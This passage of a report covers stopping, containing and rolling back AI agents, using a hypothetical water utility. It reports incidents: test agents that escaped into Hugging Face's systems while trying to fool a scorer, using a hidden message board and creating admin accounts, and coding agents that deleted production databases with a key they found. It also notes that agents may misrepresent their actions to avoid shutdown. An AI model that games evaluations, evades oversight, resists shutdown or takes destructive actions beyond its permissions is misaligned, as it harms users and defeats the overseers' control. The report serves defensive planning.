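| Running processes | A program that has already logged in may keep its session after the key stops working |
| Sub-agents | An agent that the first one started can carry on without it |
| Scheduled jobs | A job set for Sunday night will run even if the agent is off |
| Queued work | A manager may approve an order that the agent requested before the stop |

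The water company should close the gateway first, since that blocks all the agent's tool calls at once. Engineers can then revoke the agent's keys, end its processes and clear its jobs and queues. Server software often restarts stopped programs, so they also have to switch off the automatic restart. They should keep the agent's memory and logs, which investigators will need.

Sub-agents are the easiest part of an AI system to miss when shutting it down, and engineers can't end a program they don't know about. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to let agents delegate work only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. Engineers can use that record to find the sub-agents they need to end, and any they overlook lose their access when the time runs out.

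The agent must have no access to the gateway's off switch, the service that issues its keys or the system that monitors it. The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent what it is doing to avoid being shut down, but an agent can also interfere with a shutdown without that aim. For example, an agent assigned to keep a service available might restart a process that an engineer has just ended. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

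The stop also has to work when the office network is down. The duty operator needs a separate account and a phone number that someone answers at night. The company should also time a practice stop every few months, because the 16 minutes in the calculation is a guess until someone measures it.

### Trips that act before anyone decides

An automatic trip stops a system without waiting for someone to notice a problem and decide to act. Financial markets have used trips for decades. For most of the trading day, US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Nobody has to know why prices are falling for the halt to start, and the pause gives people time to find out.

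The market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in the Federal Register as *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), requires brokers to have safeguards that block erroneous or prohibited orders before they reach the market. With limited exceptions, the broker must directly and exclusively control these safeguards, so a customer who trades through the broker can't loosen them. Likewise, an AI agent shouldn't be able to loosen the safeguards that stop it.

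Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, was subject to this rule when its order-routing software failed on August 1, 2012. While handling 212 customer orders, the software sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million trades. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) puts the loss at $440 million in 45 minutes. Knight's systems produced messages about the problem before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts. The SEC charged Knight with breaking the rule, partly because it had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders coming in, a check that software could have made in the first second.

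The water company could use the same kind of comparison. If its gateway records three chemical orders but staff have opened only one restocking task, it can stop the ordering agent even if the cause is unknown. The gateway could also stop any agent that has, say, ten requests refused within five minutes. A working agent rarely requests anything it isn't permitted, so repeated refusals may mean the agent is trying to get around its limits.

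A trip can disable some of a system's functions and leave the rest running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The email agent could lose its ability to send but keep sorting messages for staff.

Outsiders can also trigger automatic stops to cause disruption. If a strange email can make the agent request something forbidden, an attacker can shut the agent off by sending enough of them. The company should therefore let each stop affect only the agent that triggered it, and make sure the company can operate without that agent for a day.

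Exchanges resume trading 15 minutes after a halt because they only want to give people time to think. But an AI agent with an unexplained fault should stay off until someone has found the cause.

### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents mentioned earlier escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents already had answers to the test and were looking for a way to fool its automated scorer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

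According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents between the early hours of July 9 and the afternoon of July 13, or about 160 an hour. The pace was uneven. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) gives 7,677 actions for July 11 alone, or 320 an hour. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports, and the agents ran their destructive cloud commands only as simulations. But enough actions succeeded to get the agents into Hugging Face's production systems.

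OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
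| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test |
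| July 20 | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its involvement |

OpenAI identified its agents as the source 11 days after the first recorded action and a week after the recorded activity at Hugging Face ended.

The warning signs were detected, so the main failures came afterward. The decision on June 27 looks worse now than it probably did then, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that sets off security alerts. Nobody had agreed beforehand which activity was part of the test and which was a reason to end it.

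On July 5 the responders blocked only the route they knew about. The response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet. The pause did little good because nobody used it to find out what the agents had been doing.

Cutting the agents off permanently took even longer. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using the main model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version and shut it down too. Stopping a single agent would have made little difference because so many were involved. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

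On June 27 the test kept running because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI has since changed how it responds to concerning activity. Software that reads the models' written reasoning now alerts researchers and security staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

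Those two half-hours would still allow about 160 actions at July's average pace, or 320 at the pace of July 11. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the alert, and on tools to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent at once. It also plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its eventual goal for severe problems is a shutdown that needs no human action.

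### What the incident shows about deployed agents

The agents in July worked under conditions that OpenAI's customers don't encounter. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking to measure everything the models could do. The test also ran without the standard instructions, the second model that reviews actions in OpenAI's products, or the software that monitors reasoning. Some agents could reason for far longer than the public products allow. Many also faced tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

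OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during this test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but this claim deserves some caution because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the incident in mind.

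The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a deployed agent will attack other systems. But even if protections cut the rate of attacks a hundredfold, the remaining attacks may be a problem at a large scale. If one in 100 unprotected runs led to an attack (an invented rate), one in 10,000 protected runs still would, which is 100 attacks in a million runs.

It is better evidence of what current models can do once their safeguards are off or fail. An unreleased model carried out most of the activity, but OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. Cotra wants developers to remove the models' motive to cheat. Until developers can do that reliably, companies that run agents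 should plan how to stop them on the assumption that an agent has already got past a boundary.

### When stopping is unsafe

Halting suits a purchase order that hasn't gone out yet, but not a valve sequence that is half finished.

Suppose a plant is switching its flow from a dirty filter to a clean one. If the dirty filter's valve closes before the clean filter's valve opens, a halt between the two steps leaves both shut while the pump keeps running, and the pressure can damage the pipes. If the clean filter's valve opens first, a halt leaves both open, which may be harmless for an hour. Engineers can sometimes choose an order in which every intermediate position is safe. Where they can't, each step needs a rule for whether the equipment should finish, reverse or hold.

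Those rules belong in the plant's controller. If an agent may start a valve sequence at all, it should only be able to request the whole sequence, which the controller carries out. Cutting the agent off halfway would then not affect the valves.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person by default, and to keep partly working when some functions fail. To apply this, the water company has to choose a fallback for each of its agent's four jobs.

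| Job | Safe state | What staff must check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading telemetry | Operators use their own screens | Whether anyone is still relying on an old summary |
| Answering email | Messages go to a staff queue | Replies the agent had drafted but not sent |
| Ordering chemicals | Unsent orders wait for a manager | Whether an order in progress reached the supplier |
| Proposing doses | The current dose stays until an operator changes it | Temporary changes that are due to end |

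Even an ordering agent can stop at a bad moment. If someone cuts it off after it sends an order for 12 tonnes but before it records the order, it may order another 12 when it restarts. The company can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and having the supplier's system reject any number it has already received.

Keeping the current dose can also be a mistake if that dose is a temporary increase and operators were relying on the agent to propose ending it. An end date in the dosing controller would lower the dose, or at least alert an operator, even if the agent was not running.

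### Running without the agent

Manual operation works as a fallback only if staff can take over before harm occurs. The water company ranks a wrong chlorine dose as becoming dangerous after four hours, so it can measure its operators against that limit. Once a month, a supervisor could switch off the agent's proposals without warning and record how long the shift takes to work out a dose from the plant's instruments. If that took 40 minutes in January and two hours in September (invented figures), the operators would still be within the limit but would be losing the skill.

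An average may not show which operators are most at risk. An operator who joined after the agent was introduced may never have calculated a dose alone, and could be the only one on duty when the agent fails. Every operator therefore needs to take a turn in these drills, and new ones should learn the manual method before they start working with the agent.

The staff know how to answer email, but there are too few staff to keep up. At six minutes per email, three clerks working eight hours each can answer 240 of the day's 300 emails, so the backlog would grow by 60 a day. The company has to decide in advance which emails to answer first. A simple filter could move any email that mentions illness, colour or smell to the top of the queue, and questions about late bills could wait.

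The company may also lose the agent through no fault of its own, either in one of the shared outages described earlier or because the provider withdraws the model for legal reasons. According to a Fortune headline, Anthropic disabled its Fable and Mythos models after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access. A utility outside the United States could lose its model this way without any technical fault.

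Switching to another provider's model restores the service, but the company would need to check again that it is safe, since a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. The replacement should start with fewer permissions, perhaps drafting replies for clerks to send, until the company has tested it on past emails. The company could also keep a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where no provider could switch it off, though it might perform less well.

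### Going back to a known good version

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one whose behaviour they trust. That means restoring everything that affects its behaviour, including the model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory. Memory is easy to overlook. If a stranger's email planted a false note in the agent's memory, restoring a copy made after that will bring the note back. The company may also be unable to restore the model, because a provider can retire the old version.

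Rolling back the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. It won't recall an email or return a delivery of the wrong chemical. The company can restore its records from a backup, but this also removes every change staff have made since the backup was taken. Staff can instead use the gateway's log, which lists each change the agent made, to reverse only those changes.

The company must also keep backups for longer than a problem might go unnoticed. If it keeps seven daily copies and an agent has been corrupting records for ten days, every copy contains errors.

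### Two deleted databases

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Crane, its founder, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, which hosted the data, a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

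Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

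The deleted data was recovered, apparently in full, by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the route the agent used deleted data at once. Railway has now added the same delay to that route. With the delay, Crane would have had two days to reverse the deletion, which took nine seconds.

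The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar experience on February 26 while using Claude Code to move a website. To save a few dollars a month, Grigorev put the website in the same setup as an online course platform, against the agent's advice. While clearing up duplicate systems, the agent loaded an old file that listed the platform's live systems and then deleted everything on the list. That included 2.5 years of students' work, as Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev had watched the agent announce the deletion and let it proceed because the explanation sounded logical.

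The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev now keeps backups that the same tool doesn't manage and runs every destructive command by hand. Each night, software builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data.

Both owners got their data back because a hosting company held a copy that neither they nor the agent could reach, though neither had planned for that. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) describes a less fortunate Swedish programme, whose backup system had failed. Its makers had to re-edit the whole season from raw footage. The broadcaster attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI, but a working backup would have saved the season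 either way.

The water company should keep its backups in a separate account that neither the agent nor the staff who run it can open with their everyday passwords. Deleting a backup should take several days and alert a second person. The backups should include the dosing controller's settings and the list of approved suppliers as well as customer records, and staff should practise restoring all of them.

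## What the controls cost in speed, and whether they slow adoption

Separate backups, monthly drills and approval points take staff time, and some controls also make the agent slower or less useful. A company should measure these effects separately, because each has a different remedy.

### What a company pays for

Reviewers' time is the easiest burden to measure. Suppose a company's agents take 200 actions a day and a person spends 3 minutes reviewing each one (all figures are invented). That takes 10 hours a day, which is more than one full-time job. Reviewing only the 20 riskiest actions takes 1 hour. If those 20 carry 80% of the expected loss, and reviewers catch the same share of errors either way, the company keeps 80% of the protection with 10% of the review time.

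Requests also spend time waiting for review. A manager who clears the queue twice a day spends only 3 minutes on each request, but an order can wait for hours. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much, but a phone alert might.

Some controls also reduce what an agent can do. The water company's email agent can no longer order chemicals. In the tests described earlier, agents running under CaMeL completed fewer tasks than agents without it. People must then do the remaining work or leave it undone.

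Engineers have to build and maintain these controls. Sinch, a communications company, found in a survey that 84% of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure. It calls this the "guardrail tax" and argues that communications infrastructure should handle much of the safety work instead. Sinch sells that infrastructure, so it benefits if the tax looks large.

The last cost is delayed benefits. If an agent would save $20,000 a month and testing delays it by six months, the company loses $120,000 in savings. But some of that delay would happen even without controls. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), from Google's research programme on how teams deliver software, predicts that most organisations will become temporarily less productive after they adopt AI. Staff have to learn the tools, check their output, and adapt testing and approval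 to a larger volume of code. Developers may write code faster, but it may then have to wait for a manual security review.

According to InfoQ (2026), the investment pays for itself in about eight months in DORA's example calculation, though DORA calls the figures a "high-uncertainty estimate". InfoQ also reports that the price of running AI models fell by a factor of 280 between November 2022 and October 2024, which has made governance, including checking output and training staff, the main expense. As models get cheaper, controls will probably make up a growing share of an agent's total cost, even if their own cost stays the same.

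### Three positions on speed

The May 2026 joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the clearest official statement of the cautious position. The agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, for now, putting resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself.

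The best argument for this caution is that adopting an agent too early can do more harm than adopting it too late. A company that adopts one too early may poison a town, while a company that waits a year loses a year of savings and can still adopt the agent.

A strict reading of the advice would rule out the water company's dosing proposals, even with an operator approving each one. But the same guidance recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, so the agencies evidently expect some agents to move beyond their first tasks. They don't say what evidence would justify that.

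Others argue that delay does harm too. If an agent could spot failing pumps a day sooner, each extra month of testing would leave customers with more failures. Competitors and attackers may also adopt the technology while a careful organisation is still testing it.

The US Department of War has made the most explicit government case for speed. Its January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War (2026) required its leading projects to show progress every month and hold a demonstration by users within six months. It gave each military department 30 days to name at least three projects to follow these. The strategy also aims to remove internal approval barriers, according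 to DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

This argument is strongest where an opponent gains from every delay. A water company has no rival competing to find a better chlorine dose. Approving a project is also different from approving an action, so an organisation could let teams start projects within a week and still require human approval before an agent does anything irreversible.

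A third group denies that safety conflicts with speed. Tsipursky, who advises companies on adopting AI and wants them to do it faster, argues that strong safeguards increase trust and so allow faster adoption. The consultancy McKinsey likewise says that spending on responsible AI helps create value rather than hindering innovation. The reasoning is plausible, since a manager who can stop an agent and reverse its changes has less to lose by trying it. But Tsipursky's evidence is professional experience, and both sources sell advice on the subject.

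### Why agent projects stall

If safeguards speed up adoption, companies without them should get stuck, and several surveys seem to support this. In McKinsey's survey of about 500 organisations, *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk as the top barrier to scaling up agents. Dynatrace, which sells software-monitoring tools, surveyed 919 leaders at large companies. About half of their agent projects were still pilots or trials, according to ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage*. Respondents most often blamed security, privacy or compliance (52%) and the technical difficulty of managing many agents (51%). *Security fears keep half of agentic AI stuck in pilots* (Williams, 2026) reports that the companies mainly blamed trouble with governing, validating and safely scaling agents, not doubts about AI itself.

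These answers are ambiguous. A manager who names security as the barrier may mean that the company lacks good controls, which would support Tsipursky, or that the security department keeps refusing approval, which would support those who want fewer controls. McKinsey's respondents also worked in AI governance, risk management or investment, so thinking about risk is part of the job for many of them.

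In June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. This is a forecast, though people often repeat it as a count of actual cancellations. Gartner also published a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees with it, but that poll covered how much their organisations had invested in agents, not whether they had cancelled any. Gartner was pessimistic partly because of the limits of the models at the time, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, Gartner listed too little risk control as a cause of cancellation, not too much.

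The obstacle to adoption may often have little to do with safety. SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* discusses McKinsey findings that business leaders see departments working in isolation as a bigger obstacle than technology infrastructure. A company with isolated departments would struggle to introduce any new system. It would also struggle to control one, because each department may adopt its own agents without telling the others.

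Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers for *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, and 74% said their organisation had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. Among organisations with the most mature governance, the figure was 81%. Sinch suggests that better monitoring lets these organisations find failures that others miss. That may be right, but they may also run more agents and so have more chances to withdraw one. A withdrawal can also be a control working as intended, so the higher rate is not clear evidence against safeguards. Sinch also reports that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicts success better than governance does, but it sells that infrastructure and has a commercial interest in the finding.

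McKinsey's best evidence for the third position is that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had raised their operating profit by over 5%. But a company that can spend that much is probably very large, with more data, more engineers and more places to use AI, and McKinsey's account of the result mentions no adjustment for company size. Companies might also have profited from AI first and then used the money to pay for safeguards.

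In *The state of AI in 2026*, a larger McKinsey survey of 1,719 people (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), companies that got the most from AI were more likely to have decided when a person must check its output. Only 92 companies were in this group, and they were also more likely to have committed leaders, redesigned workflows and large AI budgets, so this survey, too, can't show which of the practices helped.

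There is also evidence that people adopt AI without trusting it. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 95% of respondents relied on AI, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Programmers can test code before using it, so they may need less trust than a utility that lets an agent act. Companies can also adopt agents while restricting them. KPMG, another firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 130 leaders and found that 60% of organisations kept agents away from sensitive data unless a person was overseeing them.

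Together, the surveys support a weaker version of the third claim. Missing controls probably keep some agents in the pilot stage, but nobody has shown that adding controls makes adoption faster overall. A good test would give similar teams different controls and compare how soon, and how safely, they deploy their agents, which none of these surveys did.

### Do approval steps make software changes safer?

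Software companies have decades of experience with approval. Many require a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote the software, to approve important changes before release.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* surveyed people who build and run software to test whether formal approval of changes works. Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, meaning teams that delivered software slowly and unreliably. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by members of the same research programme, had reached a similar result. It calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

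DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. If the system fails after a release of 20 changes, the team has to work out which one caused the failure. The survey data were consistent with this explanation: teams with more approvals tended to have larger, rarer releases and more failures.

These findings are correlations from a survey, which is their main weakness. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after software failures, so poor performance may lead to heavy approval as well as result from it. The same problem affects the finding that approval wasn't associated with fewer failures. If troubled teams get more approval, it could be preventing some failures and still appear useless.

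Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data, including records of over a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. According to the FCA's *Implementing technology change*, 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 major changes, which usually got more scrutiny. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

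The boards may still have been useful. Major changes are more complex, and nobody knows how many would have failed without a board. Teams may also prepare more carefully when they know a board will question them. But a board that never refuses anything should have to show that it does some good.

The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that made small, frequent releases also did better than those with long release cycles. These are correlations too, but they suggest that firms can keep strict rules and still release quickly.

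DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still recommends having a colleague on the same team review each change, using automated tests to catch errors early, and giving high-risk changes extra scrutiny. It warns against treating all changes equally, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the ones that need attention. It also says the normal process should be fast enough to use in an emergency, so that nobody has a reason to bypass it. A clear process also seems to help. In the 2019 survey, respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers.

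The evidence against distant committees applies only weakly to the water company operator who approves chlorine doses. The operator knows the plant and has the instruments at hand, so this approval is closer to a colleague's review. A bad software release is also usually easier to reverse than a dose of chlorine that people have already drunk. The evidence is more relevant to a head-office committee that meets monthly to approve every change to the agents' instructions. The company would do better to have a second engineer check each small change, run automated tests, and save the committee for decisions such as giving an agent a new power.

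AI may make even a colleague's review harder to sustain. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) reports DORA's finding that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. In Faros AI's own customer data, AI use was associated with a 91% increase in the median time a change spent in code review in 2025 and a 441% increase in 2026, according to the company's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Faros sells tools for measuring such delays, but its figures are consistent with the queueing problem described earlier.

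### Widening an agent's scope in steps

Graduated autonomy is the compromise usually proposed between speed and control. The operator lets an agent do more on its own in steps, as its record justifies, and can reverse those steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. They also suggest giving each agent a trust score and lowering it when the agent behaves oddly. They set no threshold, so each company has to decide how good an agent's record must be before expanding its scope.

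A clean record proves less than people tend to think. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability p on each action. If the actions are independent, the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can ask which p would make that record only 5% likely. The answer for large n is close to

> p = 3 / n

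After 1,000 actions without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 0.3%. At four dosing proposals a day, reaching 1,000 would take more than eight months, and an error rate of 0.3% would still mean about four wrong proposals a year.

The company can combine this bound with its approval rule, under which review stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough. The table uses the invented figures from earlier and also assumes four small orders a week.

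| Action | Error rate below which approval isn't worth its cost | Clean results needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reply | 21% | 14 | Less than a day |
| Chemical order of $500 | 1.4% | 210 | 1 year |
| Chlorine dosing change | 1 in 28,000 | 84,000 | 57 years |

Experience can therefore justify letting the agent answer customers and perhaps place small orders alone, but not letting it change chlorine doses alone, because gathering enough evidence would take longer than the agent will be in use and longer than the people who set it up will be working.

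Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that someone would notice every error. If checks catch only 70% of mistakes, 1,000 apparently clean actions allow a true error rate of up to about 0.43%, not 0.3%. The formula also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. A thousand good proposals in mild weather are little evidence of how a system will perform in a heatwave, and a thousand ordinary emails handled safely are almost no evidence of how it will handle one from a skilled attacker.

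Running the agent on old records would add evidence faster. Ten years of plant data at four decisions a day would give 14,600 cases. If the agent made no errors on them, the bound would fall to about 0.02%, which is still too high for dosing. The records also contain only conditions that have already occurred at the plant, and an agent may behave differently when it is being tested.

Reducing the damage an error can do is often quicker than proving errors are rare. Suppose the controller limited the agent to tiny dose changes that expired after an hour, cutting the loss from a mistake from $2 million to $2,000. The number of clean results needed would fall from 84,000 to 84, which would take three weeks of proposals. But the agent would then need a connection into the plant, which the company has so far avoided, and saving a few minutes of an operator's day wouldn't justify one.

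The company also has to decide in advance when to withdraw the ordering agent's autonomy. One mistake in 1,000 actions raises the upper bound on the error rate only from 0.3% to about 0.47%, so the statistics alone would rarely justify a big change. The kind of mistake matters more. The agent should go back to drafting orders for a manager if it tries to use a forbidden tool, buys from the wrong supplier or causes a loss that the company can't reverse. A single case is enough, because it may reveal a fault that will recur.

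An agent should also go back at least one step when it gets a new model, new instructions or a new tool, as when the company switches providers. If providers replace models every few months, an agent that needs a year to earn its next step may never reach it. The company could shorten the wait by rerunning past cases on each new version, but it would then be relying more on tests and less on experience.

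Software can narrow an agent's scope automatically, but only a person should decide to widen it. Otherwise an attacker could have an agent behave well on cheap orders until the software allowed it to place expensive ones.

### Cyber defence, where waiting can be dangerous

The case for a fast agent is stronger in cyber security than in chlorine dosing. On July 24, three days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that AI agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security even though the incident had just shown what agents could do as attackers. Companies seem interested too. ITPro reports that 44% of leaders in the Dynatrace survey expected the biggest return from agents in system monitoring, and 27% in cyber security.

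The July incident supports the argument that slowness is itself a risk, though the Australian agency didn't make that argument. On the busiest recorded day, the attacking agents took about 320 actions an hour. At that pace, if a security analyst needed 20 minutes to answer an approval request, the attackers would take about 107 more actions before the answer came. In the approval rule's terms, waiting could easily cause a greater loss than approval prevents.

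Suppose a security agent sees one of the water company's office laptops copying thousands of customer files at 2 a.m. Disconnecting the laptop at once could stop a theft. If the copying turns out to be a legitimate backup, one employee can't use the laptop until an engineer reconnects it, so the company can reasonably let the agent act without approval. But disconnecting the plant's control network should wait for approval from someone who knows the plant, because operators could lose sight of the chlorine readings.

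A fast response also doesn't always require a language model. A fixed rule can disconnect any laptop that copies more than a set number of files, and nothing an attacker writes can persuade it to do otherwise. An agent is more useful against attacks that no rule describes, but it has to read logs and messages that an attacker may have written. It should therefore have only a few reversible powers, such as disconnecting up to five laptops an hour, and no access to the plant.

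This fits poorly with the May guidance, because a security agent needs access to sensitive logs and the power to interrupt other people's work, and few organisations could honestly call that job low-risk and non-sensitive. The July advice is to begin with lower-risk uses and widen autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It still calls for human approval of high-impact actions, with no exception for defence. The two documents are easiest to reconcile if low-risk tasks are a starting point for agents rather than a permanent limit, but then an organisation under attack today may not have an agent it can trust to respond at full speed.

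### Who bears the cost

Small utilities pay the most per customer, because much of the engineering costs the same regardless of how many people they serve. If a set of controls costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure), that adds 50 cents per person for a company serving 200,000 people and $25 for one serving 4,000. The smaller company may also have only one operator on shift at night, in which case it can't require two people to agree on an action then.

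The gap between large and smaller companies in scaling up AI agents is growing. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The survey doesn't show that controls caused the gap, and its smaller companies could include one with $900 million in revenue, which has little in common with a village waterworks. The price of running AI doesn't seem to explain the gap, since about one in five organisations of all sizes had limited their use for that reason. A shortage of skills might, as nearly 60% of respondents to McKinsey's trust survey named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI.

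Several small utilities could share a policy decision point, a set of tested rules and an engineer on call. This would spread the cost, but a failure in the shared system could affect all of them. A utility that can't afford these controls, alone or shared, should probably do without an agent, which would be a small loss for a town that gets ten customer emails a day.

When companies compete, a careful firm pays for review and testing while a careless rival undercuts it, perhaps for years before anything goes wrong. Tsipursky wants binding rules for AI developers partly because some won't cooperate voluntarily, and he suggests that customers favour suppliers who accept independent evaluation and enforceable limits. The argument for binding rules also applies to companies that use agents, since a requirement that covers every firm removes the careless one's advantage. But it also adds to the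 compliance costs that worry opponents of regulation.

A company can correctly calculate that skipping controls will save it money, even when the public loses more than the company gains. Suppose skipping controls saves a company $300,000 a year but adds $1 million a year in expected harm. If the company would pay only $200,000 of that in compensation, it gains $100,000 while everyone else loses $800,000. The loss figure in the approval rule therefore has to include harm to customers and strangers as well as the company's own costs. Water customers are especially exposed because they usually can't switch to another supplier.

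Regulators can make the opposite mistake and require too much control. If a rule delays an agent that would have found dangerous leaks sooner, the regulator doesn't pay for the damage, and the households affected may never learn that it was avoidable. A regulator that requires approval for an action should therefore have utilities report how long approvals take and how many errors they catch. It should drop the requirement where approvals cause long delays and catch almost none of the errors planted to test them.
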